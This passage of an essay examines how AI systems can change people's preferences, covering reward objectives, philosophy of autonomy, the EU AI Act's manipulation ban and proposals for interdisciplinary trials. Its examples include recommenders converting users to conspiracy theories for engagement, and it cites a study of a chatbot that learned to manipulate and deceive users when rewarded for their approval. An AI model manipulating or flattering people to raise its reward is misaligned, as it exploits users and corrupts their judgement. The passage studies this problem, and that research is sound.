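The system does best to leave Bob alone over two steps but to convert him over three, because two good scores from the converted Bob outweigh one bad score from the original. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back. Changing her preferences is optimal over a long enough period if the system can then get a higher average score than it ever could without the change. Recommender systems that maximise total engagement over time have a similar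 objective, since each click reflects what the user likes when she clicks.

The sum gives a point from the converted Bob the same weight as a point from the original, which many philosophers would dispute. The original Bob might also say that −100 understates how much he would hate being converted. But even if he scored it at −1,000, converting him would still be optimal from the thirteenth step, when the total is −1,000 + 12 × 100 = 200 with conversion and 13 × 10 = 130 without it. Either version of Bob might also exaggerate his scores to get his way.

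A designer could instead make the system look only one step ahead. It would then leave Bob's original preferences alone, but it might choose clickbait, which pleases readers at first but later disillusions them. Only a system that looks further ahead accounts for the lost trust, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon therefore removes some incentives for harmful influence and creates others.

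### Serving the preferences a person started with

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests rewarding an algorithm for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for her actual clicks. The algorithm would then get no reward for changing her opinions, as long as the prediction doesn't include the effect of the change. This protects Bob if the developers recorded his preferences before he saw any conspiracy theories.

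If they recorded Bob's preferences after his conversion, the same rule keeps him converted. The converted Bob gives every further conspiracy theory 100 points, so even if he somehow recovers and wants to be left alone, the system scores highest by converting him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because the converted Bob will say he wants more of the same.

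Lock-in would be a problem even if AI systems had no influence on people's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values also change through cultural drift, new generations and sudden changes in conditions. A system that had learned Americans' views on interracial marriage in 1972 would have been badly out of date within three decades.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. A system that served his ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, while he rated every step −10.

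### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Locks in her preferences, or leads her into a life she will hate |
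| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Still pushes the would-be poet into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave her preferences to develop as they would have without it | Rules out helpful influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Chooses clickbait and cannot plan |
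| Privileged reward | One version of her that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that the system could bring about | Often leaves only inaction |

Final reward is even more dangerous for Bob than real-time reward, since one step is enough. If the system converts him, the final Bob scores the result at 100, whereas the original Bob would have given inaction only 10. Training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because annotators rate an answer after reading it, and flattering them or withholding a fact may raise the rating. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes a chatbot that, in rare cases, began to manipulate users after training that rewarded it for their approval.

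ParetoUD, devised by Carroll and colleagues, lets a system act only if no version of the person would rate the results as worse than if it had done nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system must choose one that it could not improve for one version without making it worse for another. For Bob, only inaction qualifies, and Kanwal and Tran expect the same in most real situations. But ParetoUD can also permit questionable influence. Suppose Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank more.

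There may be no better formula that uses only these scores. Diana is slumped on her sofa, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she scores the nudge at −100, and once she is full of energy she scores it at +100. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Armstrong and Mindermann found that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without normative assumptions. Here the model specifies all the preferences, but the designer still needs such assumptions to choose between them.

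The missing information may be how the preferences changed. Bob presumably came to hold false beliefs, while Diana just got up and felt better. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people whose answers to moral questions change over time. If they have thought harder about the question, a developer should give their later answers more weight, but if they are answering partly at random, the developer should use a method that tolerates noise.

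These are tiny examples with invented numbers. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in a real product. Carroll and colleagues also remark that people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count.

### Can a system earn approval by changing the judge?

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limits on that influence. Their system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints. Two of these concern what the person herself thinks and feels.

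For inner coherence, Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and lasting commitments to values. Someone might work long hours to support her family and find that the work keeps her away from them. The system must keep conflict of this kind, added up over time, below a set limit. For reflective endorsement, it must ensure that the person is not too dissatisfied when she looks back. In symbols,

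D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is her preferences at the end, D is her dissatisfaction with τ as judged by θ_T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

The weakness is that the system can change θ_T. The converted Bob approves of his conversion, so D is close to zero. Coherence doesn't help much, because a thorough conversion leaves less inner conflict than a half-finished one. A system could end a drinker's conflict by helping him stop or by persuading him that his drinking doesn't matter, and either would satisfy the constraint.

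The other three constraints close part of this gap. The system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that a person's preferences depend on, which would probably rule out conspiracy theories. It must keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. It must not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone. But suppose an app slowly led Ruth to care more about salary and less about her mother, without telling her anything false or closing off any jobs. Ruth would be content and endorse the result, so only the third constraint could rule out the app.

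That limit is crude because it depends only on how far preferences shift and for how long. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the person's preferences and a baseline without the influence in question. They cap each distance and the sum of all the distances. Suppose Ruth would have rated the importance of salary at 4 out of 10, and the app raises this to 5 and keeps it there. The distance is 1 at every step, so she uses up a total allowance of 10 after ten steps, although her preferences haven't changed since the first. A shift of 5 points that lasted a single step would use only half the allowance. The sum would be the same if the app had instead made Ruth care more about music, by the same amount and for as long, and she was glad of it.

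Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They admit that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and they present the constraints as one possible set of normative choices.

Endorsement would be better evidence if the system had less control over it. Developers could ask Ruth which changes she would welcome before she starts using the app, ask her again after she has stopped using it for a month, and compare her answers with those of people randomly assigned not to use it. The system could still change her so thoroughly that she approved a month after stopping, but changing the answers she gave before she started would be much harder.

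### What makes a preference someone's own?

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. He described one addict who hates wanting the drug and another who is happy to want it. When the unwilling addict takes it, he acts on a desire he wishes he didn't have, so a system that keeps supplying him does not serve the person he wants to be. The theory is less useful for judging a system that turned him into the willing addict, because it is about how a person's desires fit together now, and a thorough manipulator could make them fit.

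In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster looked instead at how desires arise. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, which a person forms by unconsciously adjusting her wants to her limited options. For example, a woman whose family would never have let her go to university may sincerely say she never wanted to go. Elster thought such preferences were not autonomous and that a society should not rely on them to judge what is good for people. He contrasted them with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what she can have.

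In 2011 Ben Colburn agreed that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy but thought that Elster had not properly explained why. He argued that they depend on covert influence, a cause that can work only while the person is unaware of it. The fox could not go on finding the grapes sour if he admitted that he did so only because they were out of reach, so he has not decided the matter for himself. Someone who gives up an ambition on purpose can state her reason and keep her new preference. Franklin and colleagues draw on Colburn to reject manipulation and induced addiction while accepting learning and character planning.

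Colburn's account suggests checking a preference by telling people how an AI system influenced them and seeing whether the preference survives. Survival would not prove much, though, because in the experiment with the biased writing assistant, people's attitudes shifted just as much when they knew about the bias.

Other philosophers focus on idealised preferences, the ones people would have with full information, clear reasoning and enough time, rather than their actual ones. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for AI, based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can observe people in this idealised state, and Franklin and colleagues add that the ideal conditions are open to dispute, since some people feel their truest preferences emerge in emotional moments and not in calm reflection.

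Even an honest, fully informed adviser would face a problem when a choice changes the person's preferences. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that having a child can change what a person cares about in ways she cannot appreciate beforehand. In 2019 she and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this to policies that aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". A woman might be glad of her choice whether or not she has a child. An adviser then cannot use her later approval to decide which to recommend, even if nobody has manipulated her.

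Richard Pettigrew's answer, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is to take a weighted average of the evaluations of a person's past, present and future selves. We can try this on Bob's three steps. If the system converts him, the original Bob rates the whole period at −300 and the converted Bob at +300. If it leaves him alone, there is only the original Bob, who rates the period at 30. With weight *w* on the original Bob, conversion is better when

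−300w + 300(1 − w) > 30,

which means when *w* is below 0.45. With equal weights, the system should leave him alone. The method makes the disagreement precise, but someone must still decide how much say a future self should have when the system brought that self into being.

### Preferences about preferences

Franklin and colleagues think that any ethics of preference change needs to include what people want for their own preferences. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, like the unwilling addict's wish to stop wanting the drug. A preference-change preference is about the process by which preferences change. Ruth might wish she cared less about salary and welcome a talk with her mother that had this effect, but object to an app that caused the same change by reordering her feed.

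Such preferences could distinguish Bob's case from that of Diana, who may have signed up for the trainer because she wanted someone to push her. The dynamic-reward model cannot express these preferences directly, because its reward functions score actions and outcomes rather than changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding scores for these changes in future work.

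An AI system can change meta-preferences too. If an app taught Ruth to welcome being shaped, we would need a third-order preference to judge that change, then a fourth-order one to judge the third, and so on. Higher-order preferences are also not reliably more authentic. A gay man whose family taught him to be ashamed may wish he were not attracted to men, but that wish need not be more truly his own than the attraction. Franklin and colleagues accept that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

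Because of the regress, no highest preference can settle every question, but developers don't need one. They could ask users which kinds of influence they accept before the system can affect their answers, and let them revise those answers later without the system's involvement. Many users will never have thought about this, so their answers may depend on the wording, like other constructed preferences. Asking would still be better than assuming an answer. Kanwal and Tran call their five constraints "meta-preferences", but designers would set these constraints, which users might never have wanted.

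### Education, persuasion and manipulation

People have preferences about how their preferences change, largely because they think some ways of changing a person are better than others. A music teacher, a record salesman and an app could all lead Ruth to like opera. The teacher helps her hear more in the music, and she can use what she learns to decide she dislikes it. The salesman wants her to reach a particular conclusion, but he gives reasons she can check. The app might detect when she is lonely and play a moving aria while showing her a subscription offer. Education increases a person's ability to judge, persuasion appeals to it, and manipulation bypasses or exploits it. Franklin and colleagues cite a similar test from Sunstein, who calls an influence manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice.

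The boundaries are not sharp. Parents teach small children to share long before the children can weigh the reasons, and Aristotle thought that good character had to begin with this kind of habit. This is education because it helps the children think for themselves later, including about what their parents taught them. Honest arguments can also involve something hidden. In the experiment where a coin toss decided which option an AI agent would favour, the specialists could check every argument, but they did not know that the agent would have argued just as well for the other side.

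Designers' intentions are a poor test of whether an AI system manipulates people. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine manipulation that a system's designers never intended, and the difficulty of defining and measuring it. The engineers behind Bob's system may have wanted only to maximise his satisfaction. An experiment could show that the system changed him, but not whether it engaged his reflective judgment. To find out, researchers would also have to study what the system showed him, what he understood and whether he could easily have refused.

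### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Franklin and colleagues cited the draft of the European Union's AI Act as a sign that lawmakers care how people's preferences form. The draft banned only subliminal techniques that caused physical or psychological harm. The final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. Article 5(1)(a) now makes it illegal to sell, put into service or use an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

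- The system uses subliminal techniques that people are not conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

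The ban applies only when all its conditions are met, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so it does not cover a manipulative system that does no significant harm. Harm can be to physical or psychological health or to financial interests, according to the Act's own explanation of the rule (European Commission, *Recital 29*). The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that distort behaviour and cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

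These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not these bans. It also added two bans, on systems that generate realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. These took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

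Article 5(1)(a) concerns distorted behaviour and harm, and does not prohibit changing preferences in itself. A chatbot that lied to a pensioner until he moved his savings into a worthless fund could well violate it, even if he wanted the same secure retirement throughout. A feed that made its users care more about status over several years probably would not, because it would be hard to identify an impaired decision or a significant harm. A change in preferences could matter legally if a system used it to bring about a harmful decision. Regulators would then have to show what the person would have decided without the system, the same comparison that Carroll and colleagues need for their definition of influence. A ban on preference change itself would be easier to violate, but it would also cover therapy apps and AI tutors, whose users often want to change.

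## What would each discipline contribute, and is joint research needed?

To show what someone would have decided without an AI system, a regulator has to measure that person's preferences and compare them with those of similar people who never used the system. Psychologists know most about measuring preferences and economists about making such comparisons, but neither group is trained to judge whether a change in preferences was objectionable. Franklin and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 that researchers from many fields study preference formation together.

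### The argument for Preference Science

Franklin and colleagues begin with nudges, small changes in how options appear that steer people's choices. Nudges can also change people's preferences, because what people do affects what they like. If a canteen puts the salad first, a customer who takes it for a year may grow fond of salad. People who design nudges often defend them by saying that they only influence behaviour and leave every option open, but this defence doesn't cover the change in her tastes. Franklin and colleagues think personalised AI systems raise the same problem. They add that developers who build AI to satisfy human preferences, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed, cannot ignore its power to change them.

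The weakest step is from behaviour to preference. Choosing something makes people like it a little more, but most people in the gym trials returned to their old routines soon after the payments ended. Many nudges probably change what people do without changing their preferences much. This is still a reason to find out how often behaviour and preferences change together.

Franklin and colleagues drew a causal diagram to organise that research, with four parts: preference, behaviour, capability and choice architecture. Capability means physical and mental skills, including knowledge and willpower. Choice architecture here means the whole setting in which people act, including the time they have and what people around them do. Suppose Ruth's bank gives her an AI careers adviser that tends to suggest jobs in finance.

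| Cause | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice architecture | Preference, behaviour, capability | The adviser lists finance jobs first, so Ruth gets used to them, applies for them and picks up the jargon |
| Behaviour | Preference, capability, choice architecture | Each application gives her practice, makes her keener and prompts the adviser to suggest similar jobs |
| Capability | Preference, behaviour | She finds the work easier, so she enjoys it more and does more of it |
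| Preference | Behaviour | She likes finance more, so she applies again |

The diagram adapts the COM-B model of capability, opportunity and motivation, which the psychologists Susan Michie, Maartje van Stralen and Robert West published in 2011. Franklin and colleagues replaced motivation with preference, which they treat as something to explain as well as a cause of behaviour. They also merged opportunity into choice architecture, which hides a useful distinction. Ruth may have stopped applying to schools because she has no free evenings or because the adviser puts schools at the bottom of its list. These problems have different remedies, but both count as choice architecture in the diagram.

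They propose experiments that measure preference as the main outcome. Researchers would change people's capability, behaviour or choice architecture and see whether preferences change as predicted. They also suggest computer simulations, and studies by researchers inside technology companies, who have the data and can alter a product quickly. Companies would need ethical and legal rules for such experiments, and engineers would study the ethics of manipulation as part of their training.

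Irving and Askell (2019) made an earlier appeal of this kind in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. The paper concerns debate, a method of training AI in which two systems argue for different answers and a person judges which was more truthful and useful. The method works only if people are good judges. AI systems could not yet argue well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell suggested using human debaters. In one informal attempt, a lay judge misunderstood a question about computer science and believed the debater who was lying. When Irving and Askell announced the paper, OpenAI was already hiring social scientists for such experiments. Chatbots can now do the arguing, but someone still has to study the judges. Irving and Askell worried mainly that people would give poor answers about what they value, whereas Franklin and colleagues worried that AI would change those values.

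### Why sociology belongs on the list

Franklin and colleagues name psychology, cognitive science, computer science, marketing, economics, philosophy and law as fields that could contribute. Their list is open-ended, but neither it nor Irving and Askell's includes sociology.

The 2022 diagram describes one person at a time and includes other people as part of choice architecture. But in an office, Ruth's behaviour changes everyone else's surroundings as well as her own. If the adviser persuades a dozen of her colleagues to apply for promotion, anyone who doesn't apply may start to look unambitious, including people who have never used the adviser. The students who wished TikTok did not exist were in a similar position. An experiment that treats people separately will miss these effects, however many people take part.

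Sociologists have long studied how wants spread through groups. Kanwal and Tran cite Gabriel Tarde's theory that desires spread by imitation. They also cite an experiment in which simple software agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation increased across the whole network. Finally, they cite feminist and critical race scholars, who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and how much risk they accept.

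The effect of an AI careers adviser could depend heavily on a student's class. A student whose parents are lawyers hears about legal careers at home, so the adviser may tell her little that is new. It might do much more to change the plans of a student who has never met a lawyer. A study that reported only the average effect would hide this difference.

### What each discipline supplies and misses

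If Ruth likes banking more after a year, psychologists can suggest several causes, such as familiarity, pleasant associations and the fact that she chose it, and they have experiments to tell these apart. They also know how much people's answers vary by chance. But most of their experiments last about an hour, and they usually study people in settings the experimenter controls. So they can show that a process exists without knowing how much it matters over a year in which Ruth also gets a pay rise and a new boss.

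Economists are better at working out what caused a change outside the laboratory. They use random assignment where they can, and otherwise look for events that come close to it, such as the division of Germany. They also study welfare, or how much better or worse off a change leaves people. But they tend to treat preferences as fixed, which can make them overlook a change in wants or explain it as a change in information. This assumption also causes problems in their welfare calculations.

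Suppose the bank job pays $5,000 a year more than the school job, and the only other difference is that the school is near Ruth's family. Before using the adviser, she would have wanted an extra $8,000 a year to live far from them, so taking the bank job would have left her $3,000 a year worse off. After a year with the adviser, she would accept $2,000, so the same job leaves her $3,000 a year better off. An economist can calculate both figures but can't tell from the calculation which one measures her welfare.

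Sociologists would look at who else in Ruth's office and family works in finance, what they expect of her, and which careers her school and university made visible. These influences can last for decades, and experimenters seldom vary them. It is hard to prove that they are causes, just as it is hard to prove that friends who resemble one another became alike through influence. A sociologist may also explain differences between groups well but have little to say about why two sisters want different things.

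Philosophers can say which ways of changing a preference are acceptable and why. Lawyers know what counts as consent and what a regulator would have to prove. Computer scientists build the systems and can vary one feature at a time, though they have often treated the user's preferences as fixed.

### A year with an AI careers adviser

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following an AI's career advice after a 20-minute conversation. People can follow advice without wanting anything new, so a longer trial would have to test directly whether their wants changed.

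Suppose researchers recruit 4,000 students from 200 university courses, 20 from each, a year before they graduate. In 100 courses chosen at random, nobody gets the AI adviser. In the other 100, a random half of the recruits get it. Everyone can use a library with the same facts about jobs, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from the facts alone.

The students choose between pairs of imaginary job offers at the start, at the end of the year, and again six months after the adviser is gone. Each offer states the salary, the hours, the security and whether the job is near the student's family, which leaves less room for guesswork about what a job would bring. From many such choices, the researchers can estimate how much salary students would give up to live near their families:

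value of living near family = weight on living near family ÷ weight on each $1,000 of salary.

Suppose this starts at $10,000 a year in both groups. After a year it is $6,000 among students with the adviser and $9,000 in the courses without it. The change due to the adviser is then

(6 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −3,

or $3,000 a year less. If the difference is still there six months later, it is reasonable to call it a changed preference. The researchers would also record which jobs students really apply for, and ask at the start which kinds of influence they would welcome.

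The five-day trial that Akbulut and colleagues, including Franklin, who led the 2022 call, ran at Google DeepMind shows how easily such a design can go wrong. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a survey, and a third's had no information about them. After the first conversation, people in the memory group were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people in the third group, although their chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on. The chatbots in these two groups had different instructions, which may explain the result.

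People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so answering the same questions every day could have had the same effect. This is why the careers trial needs its 100 courses without an adviser.

### What goes wrong without each discipline

| Discipline left out | Error that remains |
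|---|---|
| Psychology | Unreliable answers hide a real change, or students pick up the adviser's vocabulary and seem to have new preferences |
| Economics | Differences in who uses the adviser, or who stays in the trial, look like effects of the adviser |
| Sociology | The trial misses effects that pass between students, and the average hides differences by class |
| Philosophy | Researchers treat every change as harm, or every change that students approve of as harmless |
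| Law | Students have not validly consented, or the results don't address anything a regulator has to prove |
| Computer science | An update alters the adviser during the year, and nobody knows which version had the effect |

Some of these errors can be large. Suppose the adviser's true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, but the researchers use a task with a reliability of 0.25, like the average risk task. Random error makes the students look more different from one another than they are, so the effect shrinks to

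0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2.

A simple trial needs roughly 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. That is 100 people per group for an effect of 0.4 and 400 for an effect of 0.2. A psychologist who replaced the task with a more reliable one could reduce the number of participants needed by several hundred.

Economists would worry about students who drop out. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 students with the adviser finish the trial, and 60 per cent of those 700 put finance first. If none of the missing 300 would have done so, the figure for all 1,000 is 42 per cent. If all of them would have, it is 72 per cent. If the figure for students in the comparison courses is 50 per cent, the adviser could have drawn students towards finance or put them off it. The economist Charles Manski, who described the reflection problem, also developed this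 way of calculating limits. The limits are wide because the result depends so much on the missing students. Akbulut and colleagues lost just under 10 per cent of their participants in five days, and a year-long trial would probably lose far more.

Without a sociologist, the researchers might have given the adviser to half of the students in every course and compared them with their classmates. Suppose that 40 per cent of students put finance first in courses without the adviser. In the other courses, 55 per cent of students with the adviser put it first, as do 45 per cent of their classmates after talking with them. Comparing classmates would put the effect at 10 percentage points, although the students with the adviser changed by 15. If the influence of classmates grows in proportion to the number who use the adviser, giving it to everyone would raise the figure to 60 per cent, an increase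 of 20 points and twice what the comparison suggests.

### Could the framework be wrong?

These numbers came from a trial design, and nobody could have worked them out from the 2022 diagram. The diagram has four parts, which allows twelve arrows between them, and Franklin and colleagues draw nine. The other three effects can still happen indirectly, through behaviour. For instance, a preference for finance can improve Ruth's skills by making her practise. Almost any experimental result would therefore fit the diagram, so it is more useful as a checklist of what to measure than as a theory.

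The lack of magnitudes matters most for loops. Franklin and colleagues warn that a recommender system can cause a runaway change in preferences, because it learns from behaviour that it has influenced. Suppose the adviser's first suggestions raise Ruth's liking for finance by 1 point, and each later round adds a fraction *k* of the rise before it. The total rise is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k).

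If *k* is 0.5, her liking rises by 2 points and then settles. If *k* is 0.9, it rises by 10 points before settling. If *k* is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies and her liking keeps rising. The arrows are the same in each case, so researchers need to estimate *k*, which may differ between people and between products.

The call defines preference so broadly that two teams could publish opposite conclusions about whether the adviser changes "preferences", if one measured how often students open it and the other how they rank careers. Even careful measures may disagree, as the 39 measures of risk preference did. In the DeepMind trial, people whose chatbot remembered them did not report sharing more about themselves than other participants did, but the number of personal disclosures in their messages rose faster. An average of two such measures would describe neither. A joint project should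 decide beforehand which measure to use for each question.

Past research gives some support to the call for joint research. Keith Chen, an economist, and Jane Risen, a psychologist, together exposed the flaw in half a century of experiments on choice and liking. But the economists Grether and Plott, who were rivals of the psychologists, also helped psychology when they tried to discredit preference reversals and failed. Disciplines can learn from each other by checking each other's work, which doesn't require a new field.

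### The costs of working together

Joint research is harder to fund. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to a national Australian grant scheme over five years. They scored each proposal from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mixture of very distant fields, using a formula that ecologists devised to measure the variety of species in a habitat. Their fitted curve is

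chance of funding = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × score)),

which gives 20.5 per cent at a score of 0 and 14.7 per cent at a score of 1. The pattern held after adjustment for the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university. Reviewers may be biased against proposals that they only partly understand, or the proposals may be less focused on average. The data cannot separate these explanations.

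Interdisciplinary research also takes longer. In *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, Leahey (2017) reports that among 854 scientists at American research centres, an increase of 0.1 in interdisciplinarity, on a similar scale from 0 to 1, went with about 8 per cent fewer articles and about 7 per cent more citations. Leahey attributes the lost output mainly to the early stages, when researchers from different fields have to plan the work and understand one another.

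Interdisciplinary work may be worth the difficulties over a career. Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, studied 44,419 British research grants. Researchers with an interdisciplinary funding record were more central in networks of collaborators, though their work did not immediately have more impact. But the data cover only awarded grants, so they leave out people who tried interdisciplinary work and never won a grant. Those who remain may be unusually able or persistent.

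Borrowing from other disciplines while publishing in one's own takes fewer resources than joint research. *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (Hindi, 2025) describes a study of 128,950 articles submitted to 62 scientific journals. Articles were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted if their titles and summaries were one standard deviation more interdisciplinary than average, but 0.9 points more likely if their references were. The penalty for an interdisciplinary topic was smaller when the references or the journal were also interdisciplinary. The publisher specialises in physics, and the results may differ for psychology journals. *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact* (Park, Maity and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that interdisciplinary work can do well without interdisciplinary funding.

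A psychologist who wants to know whether a chatbot's praise makes people like a job more can therefore borrow the control-group design from economics and run the experiment alone. In the careers trial, however, the researchers have to settle the choice of courses, the questions, the consent forms and the version of the adviser before anyone uses it, and each decision limits the others. If a sociologist points out at the end of the year that classmates talk to each other, it is too late to recruit courses without the adviser. Joint research is worth the time and money it takes for studies like this one, which are long, expensive and hard to repeat.

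### Should AI follow a role instead?

Perhaps AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all, in which case developers would have less need to study how preferences change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that they should not. Franklin and Hal Ashton, two of the four people behind the 2022 call, co-wrote it. The paper points out that preferences come from a person's values and reasons. Once a person's preferences have changed, those preferences cannot determine which version of her an AI system should serve, as in Bob's case.

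They propose that AI systems should instead meet the standards of a social role, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant, in their account, admits that it is unsure what the user wants. It helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the best option, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others for her. They argue that chatbot training already works a little like this, because annotators usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than whether it is what they personally want.

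A practical advantage of the proposal is that a regulator can check whether an adviser disclosed a payment from an employer without measuring anyone's preferences. A human careers adviser has duties like this one, rather than the goal of maximising her clients' satisfaction. The same duty could apply to Ruth's AI adviser.

Other duties are harder to check. Nobody can tell whether an adviser has manipulated students' values, or narrowed what they consider, without studying what students wanted before and after the advice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences to help. Under their approach, developers would use research on preferences differently, but they would still need it.

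AI might also change the standards themselves. By the end of the DeepMind trial, participants found it more acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot and to tell it intimate things than they had five days earlier. Every participant used a chatbot, so this is only weak evidence that chatbot use caused the change. If it did, people who negotiate the proper role of an AI assistant after years of using one may accept things they would once have refused, just as the converted Bob approved of his conversion.

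### Research programmes by late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute has the largest programme of experiments, with almost 100,000 participants by the time of Gausen's talk. Gausen lists five ways to evaluate an AI system's influence, from cheapest to most expensive: testing whether the system refuses requests to manipulate people, letting it talk to simulated users, having experts try to make it misbehave, monitoring real conversations, and running randomised trials with people. The cheapest methods are the most common, but they record only what the system does. Gausen prefers trials because the same argument may sway one person and not another.

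The institute's trials include 77,000 people in research on persuasion and 16,000 in games of deception. For a month-long trial with 3,500 people, Hannah Kirk and her colleagues adjusted the internal workings of AI models to make them more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The researchers could then compare several "doses" of one trait, as in a drug trial, which is a good example of what computer scientists can add. Franklin and colleagues recommended making preference the main outcome, but the programme does not quite do this. It defines influence as a change in what people do, believe or feel, so a change in what they want would have to show up as one of these. Gausen invited researchers from other disciplines to join.

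AI companies hold most of the data on ordinary use, and outsiders have only begun to get access to it. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The teams were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company, which could review the results only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude.

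The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the teams could see only the resulting categories and percentages. Small differences in a question's wording could produce misleading categories, as they can in a survey, and nobody could check the categories against the conversations. The teams practised on a public collection of chats, but people in that collection used AI more casually, and some questions that had worked there failed on the real data. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and has not decided how far to expand it.

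Such data can show what people ask an AI careers adviser, but not whether the adviser changed them, because percentages across conversations don't follow anyone over time. The month-long trial by Shi and colleagues came closer to measuring change. The researchers work in business schools, psychology, engineering and a media laboratory, and OpenAI gave them access to participants' conversations, so they could connect what the chatbot said with each person's later answers. But such a trial depends on a company's willingness to take part, and the company may have little reason to help if the trial is likely to find that its product changes what people want. Even the longest of these trials lasted only about a month, and answering the careers question would take about a year.
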